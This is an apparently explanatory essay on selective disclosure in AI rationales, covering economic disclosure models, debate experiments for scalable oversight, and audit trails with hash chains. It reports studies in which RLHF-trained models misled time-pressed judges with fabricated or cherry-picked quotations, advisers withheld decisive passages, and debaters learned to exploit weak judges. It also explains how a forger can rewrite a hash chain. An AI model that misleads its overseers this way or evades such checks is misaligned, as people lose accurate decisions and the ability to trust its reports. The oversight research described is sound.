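Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended the argument to a salesman with N pieces of data about a product, who may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Let θ be the product's quality, x everything the salesman knows, and r(x) what he reports. He always has the option of revealing everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high:

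E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so the two sides of this inequality have the same average over all the products the seller might be selling. Since one side is never below the other, they must always be equal. The report therefore hides nothing that would affect the purchase.

Showing evidence often has a cost, but full disclosure can still occur. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) sets the worst possible value at zero and proves that full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the value of the evidence is always at least the cost of showing it. If disclosure costs 10 in the example above, anyone with a value below 10 fails that condition. Smith's equation for a fixed cost then gives a cut-off of 20. People with values below 20 stay silent, and the judge estimates the value of anyone who stays silent as 10.

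In a written rationale, the main constraint on disclosure is the reader's attention. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In his equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst piece shown. The buyer isn't fooled, but isn't well informed either. Someone reading three quotations from a long file is in a similar position. In the file of 20 sentences, a sentence for "no" is as favourable to "no" as any sentence can be, so assuming that the other 17 are no more favourable tells the reader almost nothing.

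### When silence might be innocent

Milgrom points out that his main result gives the buyer the unusual power to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but doesn't pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the related problem of why managers often seem to withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would change the share price without harming the business. In Dye's model, the manager may have no information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

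The sender in Dye's model also has a simpler choice than the senders in Grossman's and Milgrom's earlier models. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that Dye's sender can reveal everything or say nothing, while the senders in the earlier models can make vague but true statements.

Return to values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let p be the probability that the discloser has no evidence. The judge now sees two groups of silent people. Those without evidence are worth 50 on average. Those with evidence below s are hiding it, and are worth s/2 on average. The judge's estimate for silence is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

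s = [50p + (1 − p)(s/100)(s/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(s/100)].

With p = ½ this simplifies to

s² + 200s − 10,000 = 0,

and the positive solution is s = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Everyone with evidence below 41.4 stays silent. The unravelling stops there because people who really have nothing to show keep the estimate for silence up, and people with bad evidence can shelter among them.

For other values of p, the solution is s = 100√p / (1 + √p). Because the values are evenly spread, s is also the percentage of people with evidence who hide it.

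| Chance that the discloser has no evidence | Evidence below this value stays hidden |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 9.1 |
| 10% | 24.0 |
| 50% | 41.4 |
| 90% | 48.7 |

Even a little doubt about why a discloser is silent makes it much easier to hide evidence. If only one discloser in a hundred has an honest reason for silence, about 9% of those with evidence can hide it.

The judge in this model is perfectly rational, and the estimate of 41.4 is correct on average but wrong about individuals. When p is ½, about 71% of people stay silent, and 29% of those are hiding something. The judge can't tell which ones, so people with nothing to hide get less credit than they deserve, and people with the worst evidence get far more.

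A language model that chooses quotations has more freedom than Dye's manager, because it can reveal some evidence and withhold the rest. The closest classic disclosure model is one Shin published in 2003. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the evidence in Shin's model is a set of signals, each with two possible values, and the sender can disclose any subset of them. The file of 20 sentences has the same form.

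One apparent remedy is to add a rival with the opposite interest. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* and found that a judge who is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences, may not need competing parties. For a judge without those advantages, competition isn't generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and debate between two models depends on that opposition.

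### Which assumptions fail for language models

Verified quotes satisfy one of the economists' conditions. If software rejects every inexact quotation, the model can't change the source's words inside quotation marks, and checking takes almost no effort. Grossman's example of a claim that can't be checked this way is a doctor's statement, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A model's paraphrases and conclusions are often closer to the doctor's claim than to one that is easy to check, such as a count of apples.

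Other conditions are harder to meet. Grossman's buyer can see the size of the box, but the applicant has never seen the rules and doesn't know how many paragraphs they contain. She also can't tell whether the assistant left out paragraph 6 or never received it. Her position resembles the judge's in Dye's model, except that she doesn't know p either. Letting her see a record of every passage the assistant received would remove some of that doubt.

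The judge also needs to know which conclusion the discloser favours. Buyers know that a seller wants a high price, so they can suspect that anything the seller leaves out would lower it. A model has no such obvious stake. A reader could assume that the model favours its stated answer, and therefore that anything missing from a refusal letter would help the applicant. Applied consistently, this assumption would lead the reader to reject every rationale, including the good ones, because almost all of them leave out most of the available material. Grossman's buyer can be this suspicious because an honest seller can easily disclose everything.

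Many readers aren't suspicious. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. The unravelling doesn't start if the judge takes three quotations at face value.

The theory also assumes that disclosers respond to suspicion. A seller discloses when they expect buyers to treat silence as bad news. A model that writes thousands of letters doesn't adjust to one applicant's doubts, but training adjusts it to whoever scores its answers. Training should favour fuller rationales if the scorers penalise omissions, but the three most convincing quotations in the file if they approve three convincing quotations without checking what is missing.

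Voluntary disclosure models may also be too pessimistic about bad news. Smith notes that managers often disclose it, and cites research showing that the models can't explain how often they do. Managers may fear being sued or want to seem forthcoming. A council that faces appeals has similar reasons to disclose, but it has to build them into the assistant's instructions and training.

### Training on human approval

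*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which training language models on human approval made their wrong answers more persuasive. The experiment used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward model's scores. Some versions of GopherCite were also trained this way.

The task was to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Wen and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a small model that is now several generations old, and trained it separately with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of task. The other was more general and imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

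They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to 250 questions. Each judge saw the story, the question, the two options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right, which isn't enough time to read the whole story carefully. Judges earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they didn't know which version of the model had written the argument.

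| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Task-specific reward** | | |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| All judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| **General reward** | | |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| All judgements that were mistaken | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. After training, the judges' overall approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points under the task-specific reward and 9.4 under the general one, but the answers became barely more accurate. The judges used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, it misled people far less.

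In the examples the researchers examined, some arguments used fabricated evidence and others used cherry-picked evidence. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented economic statistics, and a judge accepted the wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The untrained model also fabricated evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. In a case of cherry-picking, the question was whether characters called the Belphins were robots or an alien race. Both models chose the wrong answer, the alien race, and backed it with fragments of the story. A judge rejected the untrained model's fragments as irrelevant but said the trained model's argument "provides the evidence needed".

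A string matcher would have caught the fabricated quotations but passed any fragment the model copied exactly. Wen and colleagues give examples of cherry-picking but don't measure how common it was, so its share of the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is unknown. The rise also reflects other kinds of persuasion, including more consistent arguments and subtler fallacies.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model saw the story. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues estimated, using GPT-4o, that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't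 contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training with the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer raised its reward at the expense of correct answers. In another run, they kept the new model and prompting but withheld the full story, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy.

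The original effect therefore seems fragile, and the 65% and 70% figures aren't estimates of how often current models mislead people. But the rerun didn't test the task-specific reward or repeat the study with human judges, and Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' human results still show that people with little time accept more wrong answers when training has made the arguments more persuasive. It is also realistic for a reward model to lack the evidence, since GopherCite's developers deliberately gave theirs the quotation but never the full document.

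### Measuring omission in current models

Singha Roy and colleagues' work on smoothing comes closest to measuring this in recent systems. They found that between about a quarter and nine-tenths of research agents' conclusions were materially misleading, depending on the system. Their method can find a contrary table in a paper that the report cites, but it doesn't search documents that the report never cited, so an agent could score well by citing only papers that agreed with it. The score also combines omission with overstatement, since a conclusion can be too strong even when the report mentions all the evidence.

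Tests for deception do not measure selective disclosure on its own. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes OpenAI's description of a monitor for its o1 models. The monitor looked for cases where a model knowingly gave incorrect information or omitted "crucial information that could lead them to have a false belief". A single rate from such a monitor would combine lies with omissions. The scoring guide in *Confidently Deceptive* is too narrow for this purpose. If an assistant overlooked paragraph 6 by mistake, the guide would class the letter as an ordinary error, even though the applicant would still lose her grant.

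The definition at the start of this section suggests a more direct test. One group of judges decides each case from the rationale alone, and another decides it from the full evidence. Among rationales that contain only true statements,

omission rate = cases where the two verdicts differ / all cases.

Careful people disagree even when they read the same file, so the testers would also need to give the full evidence to two groups and measure how often their verdicts differ. This is easy with one page of rules, but with a public consultation it would mean reading thousands of responses, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

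Planting the evidence takes less work than reading the whole file, because the testers already know which passage matters. The council could write 100 test applications from people who are exempt under paragraph 6 and count how many refusal letters mention the exemption. It could then move the exemption into a separate guidance note or a longer set of rules, and count again. Because the testers choose what to plant, the test can find only the kinds of omission they thought of.

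## Using an opposing model to bring out omitted evidence

Planting evidence can show how often an assistant omits a particular kind of passage, but not whether it omitted something from the letter an applicant receives. An opposing model could look for omissions in each case. Suppose the council runs two models on the woman's application. One argues for refusing the grant and quotes paragraph 4. The other argues for paying it, and its developer has trained it to persuade whoever decides the case, which gives it a strong incentive to quote paragraph 6.

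Researchers call this *debate*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a model trained to win debates would do best by telling the truth. Selective quotation should be one of the easier deceptions to refute, since the opponent only has to find and show the missing passage. Debate also gives the two sides directly opposed interests, which Milgrom and Roberts found important when the judge is unsophisticated.

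Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of a language model has much the same structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

### A debate about a story the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds had done so. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

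1. Two copies of a model received the story, the question and one answer each to defend. The judge received the question and both answers, but not the story.
2. Both debaters wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, marking any quotations from the story.
3. Software removed capitals and punctuation from each quotation and from the story, then looked for an exact match. It labelled the quotation "verified" if it found one and "unverified" if it didn't.
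4. The debaters read each other's arguments, with the labels, and wrote again. After three rounds, the judge read the transcript and chose an answer.

The researchers told model judges to trust only verified quotations. The single adviser used the same quote checker and could write up to 300 words a round, so both formats had a limit of 900 words. The adviser defended the correct answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half.

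To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each and kept the one that a selecting model rated most convincing. Like GopherCite's reward model, the selecting model didn't have the full source.

| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| None | 60% | 48% |

Guessing would score 50%. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. The human scores with debaters or an adviser come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The score without help comes from a different set of 24 questions, so the comparison with it is less exact. Questioning the debaters between rounds made no difference to the human judges' accuracy.

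### Why persuasive advisers did harm and persuasive debaters didn't

To find out what happens as models become more persuasive, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters of varying skill and gave each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The best debater tested with humans, GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, had a rating of 141 on a scale that put plain Claude 2.1 at 0, so it should win about 69% of debates against Claude. The ratings depend only on which side the judge chose, so a developer could use them to improve debaters without knowing the correct answers.

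Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Both formats used the same quote checker, so the checker can't explain the difference. Choosing the most convincing of many drafts helps an adviser with the wrong answer find better quotations for it, and nobody shows the judge the passages the adviser avoided. In a debate, the same process improves both sides, but the side with the correct answer gains more. The harm done by persuasive advisers resembles what Wen and colleagues found after training a model on approval.

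The mistakes fit this explanation. Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of sessions with a single adviser. In 74% of those mistakes, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge did not get a key passage from it. The adviser often quoted plausible passages and avoided the ones that would have proved it wrong, even when the judge asked for them. The judge then could not tell whether the adviser was hiding anything, which is the difficulty in Dye's model of disclosure.

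People chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. The most common cause, present in 67% of those mistakes, was that the debater arguing for the correct answer chose poor quotations. Sometimes that debater left out a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. A better debater might have quoted it, but a better adviser working alone would have been even harder to question.

### Quotations with and without commentary

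To test how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues also compared transcripts containing only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4 Turbo as expert and judge. Arguments alone gave the lowest accuracy in both formats, because an expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Quotations alone gave much higher accuracy than quotations with arguments, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because they make the transcripts more natural for people to read.

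This suggests the council might do better to show its decision-maker paragraphs 4 and 6 side by side than to provide two essays about them. The decision-maker may still need some commentary, since neither paragraph mentions the applicant's father. The judge in this test was also a model, and people may need more help than a model does to see why a passage matters.

Quoting more of the source doesn't ensure that judges decide correctly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran similar sessions with people in every role, most of them from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser, even though the advisers revealed an average of 5.8% of the story and the debaters only 3.5%. The difference in accuracy presumably arose because a single adviser, arguing for one side, chose everything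 the judge saw.

The difference in accuracy barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers introduced the single-adviser sessions partway through the study, so the groups weren't perfectly matched. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared: judges scored 78% in debates and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 used fewer new quotations and was bad at defending falsehoods. Judges were wrong 13% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% when human advisers did.

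### When reading the source works better

Debate looks less impressive on other kinds of question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested it on nine sets of questions, with models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser across the tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. On questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no extra information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. More persuasive debaters still helped, though less than in the experiments with stories.

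The council's rules fit on one page, so the person deciding the case should read it. A debate makes more sense when the rules, guidance and correspondence run to hundreds of pages and nobody has time to read them all.

The usual single-adviser test may also exaggerate the benefit of an opponent, because it makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked at sessions in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen. On questions with an article, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. An opponent helped judges catch wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones, and they were more accurate overall on these questions with the single adviser.

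An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assistant is right in 88% of cases. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones. With an opponent, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then

- without an opponent: 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 86.0%
- with an opponent: 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 85.2%.

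The opponent more than doubles the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, but it also leads the judge to reject more right answers. Overall accuracy falls slightly because right answers are much more common. A council might still accept this if wrongly refusing a heating grant is worse than wrongly paying one, provided it uses the opponent only to challenge refusals.

It is also unclear whether the argument between the debaters helps the judge more than simply seeing evidence for both answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions research from 2024 in which the strongest baseline was *double consultancy*, where the judge hears a separate adviser for each answer. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and in Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges did best after one or two rounds. If the problem is an omitted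 passage, one round may be enough for the opponent to quote it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have views on the questions they ask models, whereas a judge who has never read a story has no reason to favour either answer to a question about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views and half sceptical. The AI advisers and debaters, all versions of GPT-4o, could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, but it fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

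The single adviser did the most harm to judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges improved in both formats. Debate had an advantage of 4.7 percentage points for them, but this could be due to chance.

Newer debaters haven't removed the difficulty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments without privileged access to the answers. About half the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement but still not far above guessing. A single adviser produced no improvement.

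The results for model judges varied widely. When the researchers didn't instruct the judges to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A council that automated both the judge and the debaters could therefore make worse decisions than if it had skipped the debate.

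### What both debaters and the judge need

In the story experiments, both debaters had the complete source. But if the council's search software never retrieves paragraph 6, neither model can quote it. The opponent needs access to the full rules or its own search, and someone has to make sure the collection is complete. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

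The omitted evidence must also be short enough to quote. In 26% of the mistaken debates in that study, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. An absence is especially hard to show this way. For example, if the scheme has no rule requiring applicants to submit receipts, there will be no sentence to quote as proof.

Proportions cause a similar problem. In the file of 20 sentences from the previous section, 14 favoured "yes" and 6 favoured "no". If each debater can quote three sentences, the judge sees three on each side and may think the evidence is evenly balanced. A debater could state the totals, but a string matcher can't verify them.

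Even when the right passage appears, the judge has to notice it and understand why it matters. Khan and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates judged wrongly, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Their model judges also preferred longer arguments and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to. Combining several human judgements, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A similar vote among participants in Carro and colleagues' study reached 65.3%.

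Training debaters to win could make a judge's weaknesses more harmful, because the debaters can learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. They also cite evidence from the same year that debate training can reduce attempts to game the reward, compared with a standard method in which a model gives the feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, though success fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

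An opponent may also share the assistant's mistakes, especially if it is a copy of the same model. Suppose both copies have learned to treat a person as disabled only if they receive a particular benefit, which the applicant's father doesn't. Neither would argue that paragraph 6 covers him, so the judge wouldn't hear that argument. Using models from different developers might help, but the main comparisons between debate and a single adviser used copies of one model. The best evidence that variety helps comes from studying judges. Carro and colleagues found that discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven varied model judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

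Models trained to be honest may make debate look more reliable than it is. Khan and colleagues report that models assigned a wrong answer often concede, which reveals the right answer to the judge. The researchers chose stories partly because a long narrative contains enough ambiguous passages to make a wrong answer arguable. It is uncertain whether debate would work against a model willing and able to deceive.

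A debate also can't show whether a rationale is faithful. When an experimenter assigns a model an answer and asks it to find supporting quotations, the result is post-rationalisation by design. The council might learn from a debate that its refusal was wrong without learning what led the assistant to refuse.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

For long arguments, Irving and colleagues originally proposed that the debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute until the judge has to check only one small claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models dispute a large change to a computer program. They narrow the argument to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to the question of which version of a software library the program uses. A person can check the version without understanding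 the rest.

The main objection is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes described in 2020 and which also arose in earlier experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an argument into so many parts that neither side can locate the false one, even if both know it exists. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both models can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The honest debater has to challenge one range and will almost always pick one that contains no factor.

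An opposing model can usually find an omitted paragraph much more easily than a flaw in an obfuscated argument, because it can read the rules from beginning to end. Obfuscation is a greater threat when a rationale depends on a long calculation or on inferences from thousands of documents. The opponent might then be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to quote the step that contains the error.

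A 2024 reply requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. An honest debater can then win without an unreasonable amount of computation, but loses the advantage of discussing only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep that advantage by giving the debaters different jobs. A *prover* breaks the argument into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low.

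Suppose an argument consists of ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw, because the estimator can still reject the overall argument on the grounds that one of the ten claims is false. The full protocol repeats this over several rounds. It settles most bets by comparing them with the estimator's other probabilities, and the last one by human judgement.

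A drawback is that the estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving many of its claims slightly lower probabilities. The proof therefore requires the honest prover to find a *stable* argument, meaning that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

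Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead depends on ten claims that must all be true, a single error in a random place is certain to defeat it. Each claim has only a 10% chance of being the false one, so ρ = 10.

The protocol guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The smaller the payoff, the more computation the estimator needs to stop a dishonest prover from earning as much. If the prover can't find a sufficiently stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even when the answer is true.

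The proof also assumes that the person who settles the last small claim judges it correctly. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

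## What an audit trail can prove

Suppose the woman appeals in November against a refusal the council sent in May. By then the council may have rewritten its rules, reworded the assistant's instructions and switched to a newer model. To debate the May decision properly, or rerun it with one fact changed, people need to know what the assistant received and wrote. An audit trail can keep a dated record of both, so that someone else can reconstruct what happened.

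### What to record

An audit trail for a rationale would hold at least the items below. This working list comes from the checks in earlier sections.

| Item | What the council would keep | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The application form | To rerun the case with one fact changed |
| Retrieved documents | Every passage the search returned, and which version of the rules it came from | To find passages that the letter left out |
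| Model version | The exact release and its settings | To rerun the case on the same system |
| Instructions | The full text that the council and its supplier gave the assistant | To see whether they favoured refusal |
| Output | The decision | To compare it with the rules |
| Rationale | The letter as sent, and the chain of thought if the supplier provides it | To check its quotations and claims |
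| Reviewer | Who approved the letter, when, and what they had in front of them | To judge how much the approval is worth |
| Later changes | Corrections, appeals and new versions of the rules or model | To work out what applied in May |

The chain of thought is worth keeping because, as Young found, it often mentions influences that the final answer leaves out. The reviewer's entry should include what they saw, because an officer shown only paragraph 4 would probably approve the letter.

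### A design from January 2026

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out a design that covers the whole life of a system, from the choice of model to the handling of complaints. The design keeps technical events and human decisions in the same record, so an investigator can see, for example, that someone changed the assistant's instructions on 3 April and who authorised the change.

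Small pieces of software called *emitters* attach to the tools an organisation already uses and log events in the audit trail. During development, they record the datasets, training runs and test results. They then record the system's release and any later change to its instructions, search settings or group of users. During use, they record requests, responses, triggered safety filters and incidents. Staff use a separate tool to enter their own decisions, which can be approvals, waivers of a normal control, or *attestations* (formal statements that, for example, a dataset is properly licensed). Each decision has a named owner, a reason and a scope.

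Entries go into an *append-only* store, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. Every entry has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An investigator can use the auditor interface to check the store for tampering, retrieve all entries about one model between two dates, compare two releases, or export a set of entries as evidence. The system can also log those exports to record who looked at what.

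Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with an imagined bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the trail to establish which version of the assistant was live, what instructions it had and who had approved it. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice.

The researchers also wrote a small open-source program that implements part of the design and connects to common development tools with little extra code. They did not evaluate it in a working organisation. They leave it to future research to study how auditors and regulators would use such a trail, and whether keeping one changes anyone's behaviour. So far, the work shows that the software is feasible, but not that it improves decisions.

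The program also keeps too little information for anyone to check a rationale. For each request, it stores hashes (short codes calculated from the text) of the request and the response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview that the organisation can redact. The design lets the organisation keep fuller logs elsewhere, under tighter access. A council that relied on the program alone could show which version of its assistant was live in May, but it couldn't read the woman's letter or see whether the search had returned paragraph 6.

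### How a hash chain reveals changes

An append-only store is only as trustworthy as the person who administers it, because that person may be able to switch off the restriction. A *hash chain* makes unauthorised changes detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry's code depends on the code before it:

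h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i),

where h(0) is a fixed starting value. Take a chain of three entries, with short invented codes in place of the real ones, which are 64 characters long. Someone later changes entry 2 to "Search returned paragraph 4", so that the assistant appears never to have received the exception for carers.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
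| 1 | Application received: seven months' residence, moved to care for father | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Search returned paragraphs 4 and 6 | b940 | 2fd8 |
| 3 | Letter sent: refused under paragraph 4 | e35a | 91c7 |

Entry 3 has the same text as before, but its code changes because h(2) is one of the two inputs to h(3). If the chain had another thousand entries, all of their codes would change too.

A forger who edits entry 2 but leaves the old codes in place will fail the first check, because an auditor who recalculates the chain will get 2fd8 where the file has b940. A more careful forger will also recalculate h(2) and h(3) and save the new codes. The altered chain is then consistent, and the only way to expose it is to compare its h(3) with a copy of the original that the forger can't reach. An ombudsman who received "e35a" in May could do this in November without seeing any of the entries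 in between.

Without that outside copy, the owner of the file can change earlier entries undetected, or delete the last entry and leave a valid chain of two. The design by Ojewale and colleagues allows for digital signatures and outside timestamping services, but their program has only the chain. Even if the council sends the ombudsman a code every midnight, it can still alter that day's entries until midnight without anyone noticing.

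A hash chain also doesn't protect against an event that nobody recorded. If the software never logs the search, the trail goes straight from the application to the letter, but both codes are still correct and the ombudsman's copy still matches. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) makes the same point about such methods, which protect existing records but don't determine which events a system must record.

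### Four properties of a record

A tamper-evident trail can still give a false account of a decision, so it helps to separate four properties that a trail may have.

| Property | Question | How the council could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the entries since the software wrote them? | Recalculate the chain and compare it with a code held outside |
| Completeness | Does the trail contain every event it should? | Compare it with an independent record, such as copies of posted letters |
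| Accuracy | Were the entries true when the software wrote them? | Compare them with the original form, rules and settings |
| Faithfulness | Did the recorded rationale produce the decision? | Rerun the case with the stated reason changed |

A hash chain provides evidence only that the stored log has not been altered. Ojewale and colleagues describe a verified timeline as complete "relative to the stored log", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is a complete record of what happened. Fixed rules can expose some gaps, but only those that someone anticipated. For instance, Ojewale and colleagues' design lets an industry require an approval before every release, so that a release without one stands out. The council could similarly print the number of the trail entry on each letter, so that a letter without a number would reveal a missing entry.

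Inaccurate entries can come from ordinary faults. Suppose the search returns twenty passages, but the software cuts the list to the first ten before passing them to the model. If the trail records all twenty, it will suggest that the assistant ignored a paragraph it never received. The council should therefore record the exact text that reached the model. Similarly, a supplier might update a model without changing its name, so that the entry for the model version becomes wrong without anyone at the council touching it. (Cryptographic proof that a particular model ran is a separate technique.)

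If the entry for the letter is accurate and unaltered, it proves that the council gave the woman that reason on that date. This is useful in an appeal, because the council can't quietly replace a weak reason with a better one. But it doesn't prove that the reason led to the refusal, because the trail would contain the same letter if her postcode had decided the matter. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. Adding the chain of thought to the trail still wouldn't prove that the stated reason led to the refusal.

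A good trail gives the council the information it needs to rerun the case with only the postcode changed, and so test whether the postcode affected the result. But the council also needs access to the model. Once the supplier withdraws it, nobody can run the test, even though the trail records which model was used.

### Finding what the letter left out

A trail is more useful against selective disclosure. If it lists every passage the assistant received, software can show a reviewer the ones the letter didn't quote. In the woman's case, these would include paragraph 6. The council also couldn't claim that the search had missed that paragraph, so it would lose the innocent explanation that protects a silent manager in Dye's model.

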